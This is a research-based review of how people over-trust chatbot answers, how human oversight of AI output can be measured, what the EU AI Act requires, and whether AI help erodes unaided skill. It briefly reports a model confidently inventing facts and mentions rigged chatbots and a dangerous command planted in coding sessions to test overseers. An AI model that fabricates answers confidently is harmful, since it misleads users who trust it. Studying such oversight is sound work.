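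The researchers chose questions about details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong, and never told participants the model's name. In the first experiment (1a), participants could query the model live. From the second (1b) onwards, they saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. In the last experiment, the answer appeared without participants asking for it.

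In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These are the results:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
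| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The widely quoted fall from 44 to 3 percent in people admitting they didn't know comes from experiment 1b alone and is the largest fall in any of the experiments. The fall in accuracy from 27 to 9 percent comes from the unpaid groups in the three later experiments combined. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* says payment raised the willingness to admit ignorance from 3 to 8 percent, but those numbers come from different experiments. Within experiment 3, payment raised that willingness from 2 to 8 percent.

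Payment helped a little in other ways. With payment, people in experiment 3 asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were correct. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to make people admit ignorance when AI was available, but it made a similar difference with and without AI. Even so, under experiment 3's payment rules, the average person would have lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

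Many participants seem to have copied the model's answers. According to the study's marking key, one of the model's 18 stored answers was acceptable (a green turtle) and another was half right (white football shirts, but with the wrong trim). Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6 and 11 percent, about the same as the unpaid groups with AI. Some of these people must have been able to answer some questions correctly themselves, since about 27 percent of answers were correct when nobody had AI.

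### Why people accept answers

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that a fluent answer may remove the sense of difficulty that usually makes people stop and check. Research from 2005 by Koriat and Bjork, cited in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), supports part of this explanation, since it found strong overconfidence when material felt easy to process. Freire, Nahon and colleagues write in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that fluent dialogue also encourages people to see understanding behind the words. But neither the puzzle experiments nor the film experiments varied how fluent the advice was. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people the same wrong answer in confident prose and in halting, uncertain prose. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether fluency,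 trust or the ease of committing to an available answer explains their results.

People may also accept answers to save effort. The puzzle experiments give this explanation some support, because people rejected more wrong answers when they had a reason to try. It explains the film results less well. People can't work out the color of a turtle in a film by thinking harder, and writing "don't know" takes less effort than asking a chatbot and copying its reply. If saving effort were the main motive, more people should have written "don't know".

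The evidence for trust is more direct, despite the questionnaire's timing, and a survey is consistent with it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The workers judged for themselves how hard they had thought, and the survey can't show whether trusting the AI made them think less. They may instead have trusted it on easy tasks that needed little thought.

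In that survey, confidence in one's own skill was associated with more scrutiny. If inflated confidence stops people from checking, it would therefore have to be confidence in the particular answer. AI clearly raised that confidence in the one film experiment that measured it. Without payment, the average was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. But participants gave these ratings after they had answered, so they may have felt confident because they had accepted the AI's answer. In that case, confidence would explain why they didn't go back to check but not why they accepted the answer.

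People also misjudge their own performance when AI helps them. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied people who used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the US law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the main figures, from two studies with 246 and 452 participants. In the first study, people with ChatGPT scored about 3 points above a comparison norm but overestimated their own score by about 4 points. They overestimated even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves most, but with ChatGPT this difference shrank or disappeared. That makes sense if people were judging the quality of an answer that the chatbot had largely produced.

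*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) did not find this. It asked 704 people to predict their scores on a final test, and those who had used AI were not significantly worse at predicting than those who hadn't. All groups slightly underestimated their scores. Predicting a test score differs from rating an answer that a chatbot has just supplied, so AI may inflate people's confidence in the answer without changing how they see their own ability. The proof–belief gap that Hümmer and colleagues reported can't settle this, because it comes from comparing different groups of respondents.

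### When accepting is sensible

The main objection to calling it a failure when people accept a chatbot's answer unchecked is that chatbots are usually right. People don't check every fact they get from a pharmacist or a train timetable, and someone who checked everything a chatbot told them would lose much of the benefit of asking. Shaw and Nave accept this point.

The puzzle experiments support the objection more than their headline results suggest. In the first, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, compared with 46 percent for people who worked alone. If people kept using it the same way, they would do better than people working alone as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. Without the hidden instructions, a current chatbot would solve nearly all of these puzzles. A participant had good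 reason to assume that the chatbot was better at them than she was.

Marcoccia and colleagues designed the film experiments to meet this objection. They argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person knew at the time, and participants had no way of knowing that they were using a poor model. A traveller who goes to the wrong platform because a station clerk misdirected them hasn't necessarily been careless. Three newer models answered most of the same questions correctly when the researchers tested them in July 2026, although all three failed the question about the car one character drives. Someone used to chatbots of that quality could reasonably have expected good answers.

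Using a bad model shows how much harm misplaced trust can do, but it doesn't show that the trust was unreasonable. To test that, researchers would need to give people evidence about the model's reliability and see whether they act on it. For instance, they could tell one group beforehand that the model often invents visual details. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much as a bad model's advice does.

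The effect of payment is better evidence against the objection. Participants in the film experiments got no feedback, so being paid for accuracy gave them no new information about the model. If they had been sure that its answers were better than their own, they should have asked for them just as often when they were paid. They asked less often and got more answers right, so at least some of them had doubts that they didn't act on when nothing was at stake. A defender of delegation can fairly reply that it is sensible not to bother when nothing is at stake. But even with payment, 8 percent declined to answer when they had AI, while the same payment led 41 percent to decline without it, which suggests that most people were still far too sure.

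People can also check an answer before accepting it, and many answers take little effort to check. In the bat-and-ball problem, adding the two prices takes a few seconds. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely the check is to catch the mistake and how much harm the mistake would do. Suppose that Ana's chatbot gets 95 percent of her budget lines right and that she would catch nine in ten mistakes by looking at the bill. If the insurance line were wrong, she would be $540 short in March. Checking that line takes less than a minute and is worth about $24 to her on average (5 percent of 90 percent of $540). Spending the same minute checking her email about shift swaps would be worth almost nothing.

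This defence of delegation therefore works only for people who know roughly how reliable the chatbot is on their task. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw worries that people who see an AI do well at structured work such as coding will also trust it on subjects where it makes more mistakes. They get little warning from the chatbot's tone, since it may describe a car that doesn't exist as confidently as it explains a correct sum.

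### From one question to a conversation

Every puzzle and film question had an answer the researchers could mark right or wrong, and people finished each question before starting the next. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw calls his experiments a clean demonstration, not a complete map of everyday use. His experiments let people ask the chatbot as many follow-up questions as they liked, which is closer to normal use than the film experiments, where people mostly saw one stored answer and couldn't question it.

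A longer conversation gives people more chances to catch a mistake. A later answer may contradict an earlier one, or a plan may conflict with something the person knows. Ana knew when her insurance was due, whereas few participants had ever seen the turtle. People may well accept fewer wrong answers about their own lives than about bats, balls and films. The many corrections in the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied are consistent with this.

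But a longer conversation contains more answers, and one that the person accepts early can shape the rest of the conversation. If each of ten answers independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one is. Someone who catches a fifth of the mistakes, about the rate in the puzzle experiments, would still miss at least one about a third of the time. The true risk could be higher, because a mistaken assumption in the second answer may reappear in the next eight, and after seeing it so often the person may no longer think to check it.

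## How human oversight of AI output can be measured

The easiest thing to count about a person's oversight is how many of a chatbot's answers they accept, but this shows very little about how good the oversight is. Suppose that users A and B each get 100 answers, of which 75 are right and 25 wrong. Each accepts 80 and overrides 20, but they don't override the same ones:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
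| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers overridden | 15 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Right answers overridden | 5 of 75 | 15 of 75 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 20% |
| *d*′ | 1.75 | 0 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a person overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that they override. B overrides right and wrong answers at the same rate, so B's choice of which 20 to override is no better than random. If A replaced every wrong answer she caught with the right one, 85 of her final answers would be right. B would have at most 65 right, compared with 75 if B had accepted every answer.

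### Sensitivity and the threshold for overriding

The last row of the table, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two rates. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to oversight, with the AI's errors as the signal. If *H* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

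*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1, and 16 percent about −1. For A, this gives 0.25 − (−1.50) = 1.75. For B, the two rates are equal, so the result is 0.

Suppose that every answer makes a person suspicious to some degree. Wrong answers cause more suspicion on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. *d*′ is the distance between the average suspicion for right answers and the average for wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. If A saw a right and a wrong answer side by side, she would pick out the wrong one about 89 percent of the time, while B would do so 50 percent of the time.

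How well people can tell right answers from wrong ones is separate from how suspicious they must be before they override an answer. The usual measure of that threshold is *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], and a lower value means the person overrides on less suspicion. If A became more willing to override, she might reject 20 wrong answers and 14 right ones. Her *d*′ would hardly change, at 1.73, but *c* would fall from 0.62 to 0.02 and her acceptance rate from 80 to 66 percent. She would catch five more mistakes but make nine more needless overrides, which is worthwhile when she is checking doses of medicine but not emails about shift swaps.

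An AI can shift a person's threshold without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some got only tools for exploring the evidence. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was there. Their *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than for people working alone, depending on what came with the recommendation. The signal in this experiment was the theme, not an AI error. In a criminal investigation, a similar shift would mean accusing more innocent people and missing fewer guilty ones.

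Benk and Miller found no effect of task knowledge on the threshold. They conclude from this that experts are just as susceptible as novices, although their participants were laypeople.

The formula for *d*′ gives no finite value when someone catches every mistake or never raises a false alarm, because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study of whether people can recognize AI teammates. With this correction, a perfect score on 25 wrong and 75 right answers gives a *d*′ of 4.55, but a perfect score on 5 wrong and 15 right answers gives only 3.25. Corrected scores are therefore hard to compare between tests of different lengths.

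### When the person answers first

Even a high *d*′ doesn't show how the chatbot affected A's answers. When A accepts a right answer, she may have recognized it as right or may already have had it in mind. To separate these cases, researchers have people answer before they see the AI's answer and then let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 used this procedure.

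For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose Jonas, the choir treasurer, guesses that food for the party will cost 200 euros. The chatbot estimates 300, and he settles on 250. The weight is 50/100, or 0.5, because he moved halfway. It would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down.)

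If the chatbot had also said 200, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined, even though the agreement might have made Jonas more confident. If it had said 202 and he had rounded up to 210, the weight would be 5, which suggests enormous influence where there was almost none. The formula also doesn't measure accuracy. If the food really costs 200 euros, moving halfway made his estimate worse. Averages can also hide differences between people. Someone who fully adopts half of the advice and ignores the other half gets the same average as someone who always moves halfway.

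*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures for answers that are either right or wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose that user C answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the chatbot's answers and can then revise her own:

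| C's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Cases | What C does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches in 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Keeps her answer |

C's relative AI reliance is 15/25, or 60 percent, and her relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70 percent. She ends up with 72 right answers, more than the 60 she got alone but fewer than the chatbot's 75. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the final result beats both the person alone and the AI alone. C would have met that standard, with 76 right answers, if she had switched in 19 of the 25 cases instead of 15.

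Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance don't mean much separately. A person who always follows the AI has 100 percent relative AI reliance and 0 percent relative self-reliance, and a person who never follows it has the reverse. If someone can't tell good advice from bad, the two percentages should add up to about 100.

By this test, the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment did badly. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time by design. Those who got no explanations mostly kept their first answers when the AI disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer in 29.6 percent of disagreements when it was right (their relative AI reliance) and 28.1 percent when it was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 71.9 percent), which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues see the self-reliance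 figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but people kept their first answers almost as often when the advice was right.

Other participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9 percent and their relative self-reliance was 69.5 percent, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.2. The explanations may have helped a little, but people working alone were right only about 55 percent of the time, so participants had little knowledge for judging the advice.

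Relative AI reliance can be undefined when the person is an expert, and relative self-reliance can be undefined when the chatbot is very accurate, because the cases each measure covers may never occur. Both measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer. These make up 65 of C's 100 cases, including 15 where both start with the same wrong answer.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's. This measure doesn't separate cases where the AI influenced the person from cases where they agreed from the start. C's agreement fraction is 83 percent, but she had already given the chatbot's answer in 65 of those 83 cases. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. C's is 18/35, or 51 percent, but this figure doesn't distinguish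 her 15 good switches from her 3 bad ones.

Even "overreliance" can refer to very different numbers for the same person. C's final answer matched the chatbot's in 18 of the 25 cases where the chatbot was wrong, or 72 percent. Her first answer was right in 10 of those 25 cases, and she gave it up in 3 of the 10, or 30 percent. Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the right answers given up by all cases where the person and the chatbot initially disagreed, which for C gives 3 of 35, or 9 percent.

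Studies seem to disagree about how easily AI misleads people, partly because they count different cases. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people rejected only about a quarter of the wrong answers the AI gave them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed more than 41,000 judgements on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos and found that people rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time. That figure covers only cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's, whereas many people in the puzzle experiments would have reached the wrong answer without help. The people in the puzzle experiments had also chosen to ask the AI, perhaps because they had no answer yet.

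The 80 percent also does not mean that people judged the advice well. They adopted right advice in only 34 percent of disagreements, and the two rates together give a *d*′ of about 0.4. Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice, rather than catching wrong advice, as a hit. This leaves *d*′ unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, so in their study a high *c* means a person tends to reject advice.

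Asking people to answer first also changes the behavior that researchers want to measure, because it makes everyone think before they see the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers developed these measures mostly for tasks with fixed right answers, where the person either accepts or rejects the advice. Text from a chatbot often has no single right version. Researchers could mark each line of Ana's budget right or wrong, but if the chatbot left out the dentist, she would have no line to override.

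### Traces of the process

In an open-ended conversation, researchers can instead measure what the person does along the way. One measure is the share of the person's turns that contain their own input, which was two out of four in Jonas's coded conversation. This share doesn't reflect the quality of the input. It can also be low for an expert, who would score only 20 percent after putting everything into one long message and then approving four good drafts.

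The longest run of turns in which a person adds nothing of their own also shows how their contributions are spread over the conversation. Suppose two people each contribute something in five of their ten turns. One contributes in every other turn, so her longest run is one turn. The other makes all his contributions first and then types "continue" five times, so his longest run is five. A long run shows where the chatbot carried on without new information from the person and where an early mistake could have spread, although the person may still have read every word.

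Reading time is most useful as a measure of oversight when it is very short. Someone who accepts a 600-word answer after five seconds can't have read it, but someone who takes ten minutes may have studied it or been doing something else. More time doesn't guarantee better judgement. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who had only the exploration tools took 48.5 seconds per decision and people who got a recommendation alone took 28.9, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

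A record of the sources someone opened shows that they looked outside the conversation. It doesn't show whether they read the sources, or whether the sources were independent of what the chatbot had told them. It also leaves out checks that have no digital trace, such as when Ana looked at her insurance bill.

The amount of text a person changes in a chatbot's output is a poor guide to how much they thought about it. Ana's most important correction replaced one number, whereas someone who makes a letter friendlier may change half its words without changing the content. A person who carefully checks a correct answer has nothing to edit.

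*PAUSE* describes one attempt to turn such traces into a single figure, the "Offloading Score" by Padmakumar and others (2026). The score uses logs to reconstruct how the person would have worked without AI, then estimates the fraction of mental effort they handed over. Padmakumar and others validated it with 40 software developers. A high score means that a person offloaded much of the effort, but not necessarily that they surrendered control of their reasoning.

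### Planted errors, questionnaires and labelled logs

In a planted-error test, researchers put mistakes into the AI's output and see how many of them people catch. Shaw and Nave did this with a rigged chatbot, and Anthropic did it by slipping a dangerous command into its testers' coding sessions. Natural mistakes are harder to study. If a chatbot is right 99 percent of the time, researchers would have to check about 2,500 answers to find 25 mistakes.

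A good test also includes correct output, because someone who rejects everything would catch every mistake. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, and ordinary users of its coding agent refuse about 3 percent of all requests. Treating these as the detection and false-alarm rates gives a *d*′ of about 0.8. This figure is rough because the rates come from different people and some of the ordinary refusals were surely justified.

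The test needs plenty of mistakes too. A person who catches 15 out of 25 has a detection rate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 79 percent. Catching 3 out of 5 is also 60 percent, but the interval runs from 15 to 95 percent. But people who find a mistake in every fourth answer will probably start looking for them, which they might not do in ordinary use. If the test takes place during real work, someone also has to remove the planted mistakes before they do damage.

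Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider testing professional overseers by having them monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty output and override it correctly. They warn that such testing takes a lot of money and expertise, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after an update to the AI or a change of staff.

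Questionnaires are much cheaper. *PAUSE*, for example, asks how often people did certain things in the last two weeks, and scores each item from 0 to 4. It converts the average for each of four areas (reasoning, creativity, learning and communication) to a score from 0 to 100, but gives no overall score. Higher scores mean more offloading. An average of 2 becomes 50, the bottom of the "moderate" band. Two short exercises add some behavior to the self-reports. In one, people look for the main flaw in a research claim, and get 0 points for finding it and 4 for concluding that the claim is sound.

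*PAUSE* states that there is no evidence yet for its reliability or validity, and that the boundaries between its bands were chosen because they are easy to read. Other questionnaires, such as a 22-item AI Dependence Scale, have gone through validation. But people answering a questionnaire can't report mistakes they didn't notice, and the belief–performance gap in the German survey suggests that people can be sure of wrong answers. Similarly, Raees and Papangelis point out that ratings of trust don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

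Researchers can also have a language model label conversation logs, as in the studies of Claude conversations. This covers far more people than an experiment can, and it captures what they do in ordinary use. But labelling errors especially distort estimates of rare behavior. Suppose that 5 percent of turns contain a correction, and that the model recognizes 90 percent of them but also mislabels 10 percent of the other turns as corrections. It would label 14 percent of all turns as corrections, almost three times the true share. Researchers therefore have to check a good sample of the labels by hand, which is difficult if privacy rules keep them from reading the conversations.

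| Method | Validity | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-error test | Strong for the kinds of mistakes it includes, uncertain for other tasks | High, especially with professionals | Records individual failures, which an employer could use against people |
| Questionnaire | Covers habits outside the chat, but people may misjudge their own | Low | Can be very good, since *PAUSE* calculates scores in the browser and sends nothing |
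| AI-labelled logs | Reasonable for what people typed if someone checks the labels, weak for silent checking | Low per conversation once researchers have access | Requires processing private conversations, even if researchers see only totals |

### What oversight requires besides catching mistakes

Suppose that a bank uses an AI to assess loan applications and that Piotr, an employee, has to confirm each decision. He might do well on a planted-error test and still be unable to protect a single applicant. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer has to meet four conditions:

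- *Causal power*: Piotr can change the outcome. If the bank ignores his overrides, he has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work.
- *Epistemic access*: he knows enough about the system, the risks and his own options to tell when to step in and how.
- *Self-control*: he can decide freely and act on his decision. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
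- *Fitting intentions*: he wants to reduce the risk. If his bonus depends on how many files he closes, he may see a mistake and let it through.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. So a bank that gives Piotr no working override shouldn't blame him for the AI's decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They also consider the organization around the overseer, such as how much time it allows. If Piotr needs three minutes to check an application but has only one, training him to spot mistakes won't help much.

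These conditions need separate tests. The bank could enter an override and see whether the decision about the applicant changes, or ask Piotr to explain where the system tends to go wrong. It could also compare the time he has with the time a careful check takes, and see whether he overrides more often when overrides don't count against his bonus.

Oversight can also be measured by its results. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. This can differ from skill at spotting mistakes, as it did for User C from the yes-or-no questions. When she and the chatbot disagreed, she was much better than chance at telling who was right, with a *d*′ of about 0.8. But she turned down ten right answers and resisted only seven wrong ones, so the chatbot would have scored higher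 without her. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how likely and how severe the harm is. By that standard, C's oversight could still be worthwhile if the seven mistakes would have done more damage than the ten needless overrides.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum's summary, they must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system.

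These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The earlier date would apply to Piotr's loan system. Ana's private budgeting isn't in any of these areas.

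Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so it leaves open how to measure oversight. A company could use a checklist and tick a box once it has told its overseers about automation bias, but Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that it could pass such a checklist without having effective oversight. Overseers who know about automation bias may still fall for it, and only a test with actual mistakes can show whether they do. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an empirical test when the checklist doesn't give a clear result.

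### Choosing a measure

Coding each turn of a conversation gives the best evidence of whether the person directs it. A score on the Human Agency Scale can't replace this coding, since it may reflect how much information the task needed. The best evidence of how well someone checks AI output is a planted-error test that reports both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To measure how the AI changed people's answers, researchers need each person's answer from before they saw the AI's advice, and then either the weight of advice or the two reliance measures. A questionnaire can cover habits across many tools and tasks. An employer who wants to know whether oversight reduces harm should compare outcomes with and without the overseer.

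A person could do well on any of these measures without controlling the reasoning. Someone could catch every planted mistake by pasting each answer into a second chatbot and accepting its assessment. Someone else could add facts in every turn while working towards a goal the chatbot proposed. A loan officer might improve the bank's results by applying a rule he doesn't understand.

People can also be in control and leave little evidence of it. All three of Ana's turns contain own input, so her conversation would score well on that measure. But one budget with one known mistake is far too little data for a useful *d*′, and the log doesn't include the paper bill or the cut to the restaurant money. Researchers who had her first plan, the log, the bill and the finished spreadsheet could make a good case that she controlled the reasoning behind this budget. They would still have to test her without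 the chatbot to find out whether she could draw up the next one alone.

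## Whether people can still reason without the chatbot afterwards

In several randomized trials, people who had just had a chatbot's help did 6 to 17 percentage points worse without it than people who had worked alone throughout. Most of these trials tested people within minutes, and the results look more like missed practice than lost skill. When students had to do some of the work before the AI helped, the loss was often smaller, and in the largest trial students learned more with AI than without it.

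### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first trial, everyone got 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12 problems, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other worked alone. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the result. It was then removed without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems unaided.

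The second trial repeated this with small changes. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. It had five questions with AI and three without. A whole session took about 13 to 15 minutes, so people had the AI for roughly ten minutes.

Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and mistakes carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as giving up. The table gives the results on the final problems. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two average solve rates divided by the spread of individual scores.

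| Trial | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | *d* | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the damage. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but almost anyone could solve three with the AI's help. This removed 3 percent of the AI group and 26 percent of the group without it, so the people left in the second group were stronger. In the second trial, they used a short test before the AI appeared to decide whom to exclude, and the two groups lost similar shares. The gap in solved problems was 6 points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was no longer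 statistically significant.

Much of the gap between the groups may come from practice that the AI group missed rather than from lost skill, since people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, whereas many people with AI had copied answers.

That doesn't explain the skipping as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of, but they measured neither. People may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool. In the second and third trials, the researchers took a sidebar away from the comparison group too, but it held only solutions people had already seen or general test tips, which few people would miss.

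### Hints, answers and people who ignored the AI

At the end of the second trial, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 61 percent who mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. The 27 percent who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups hadn't differed significantly on the initial test.

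These results don't show that hints are harmless and answers are not, because the people who asked for hints may have been different to begin with. The other 12 percent, 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all, evidently were. They solved 89 percent of the problems, 12 points more than the comparison group, although both groups had practiced without AI. The three easy problems at the start didn't detect this difference, and they could also have missed one in the people who asked for hints.

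Because access to the AI was randomly assigned, the trial can still show that having it lowered the group's results by about 6 points on average. People who ignored the AI can hardly have lost anything by having it. If those who asked for hints also lost nothing, which the trial can't establish, then those who asked for answers lost about 10 points on average.

### Learning a programming library

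In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something closer to learning at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

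The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The widely reported "17 percent lower" is therefore a difference of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster.

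The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors are hard to fix without understanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by fixing them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI.

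They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six patterns among 24 people:

| Pattern | What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
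| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Asked the AI again and again to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33 percent. This doesn't show that asking for explanations protected anyone. Shen and Tamkin drew up the patterns after the experiment, the highest average comes from a pattern with only two people, and better programmers may ask better questions. Splitting the programmers without AI by score would also have produced a stronger and a weaker half.

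The four people in the last row sent between 5 and 15 messages, took the longest and learned the least, so a long exchange doesn't show that someone is learning. It also didn't matter whether people pasted the AI's code or retyped it. Retyping takes more time, but people can do it without thinking about the code.

### Thinking aloud in Connect Four and Othello

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied individual messages. They used late positions in Connect Four and Othello because a computer can work out the best move in them. Participants made one move alone, then could chat with an assistant for the rest of the puzzle. The assistant, a version of GPT-5.5, received an image of the board and the best next move. The researchers instructed it to coach but allowed it to name the move if someone asked. The quality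 of the advice therefore varied little, while its form depended largely on what people typed. Participants then played similar positions without the assistant, one in Connect Four and two in Othello.

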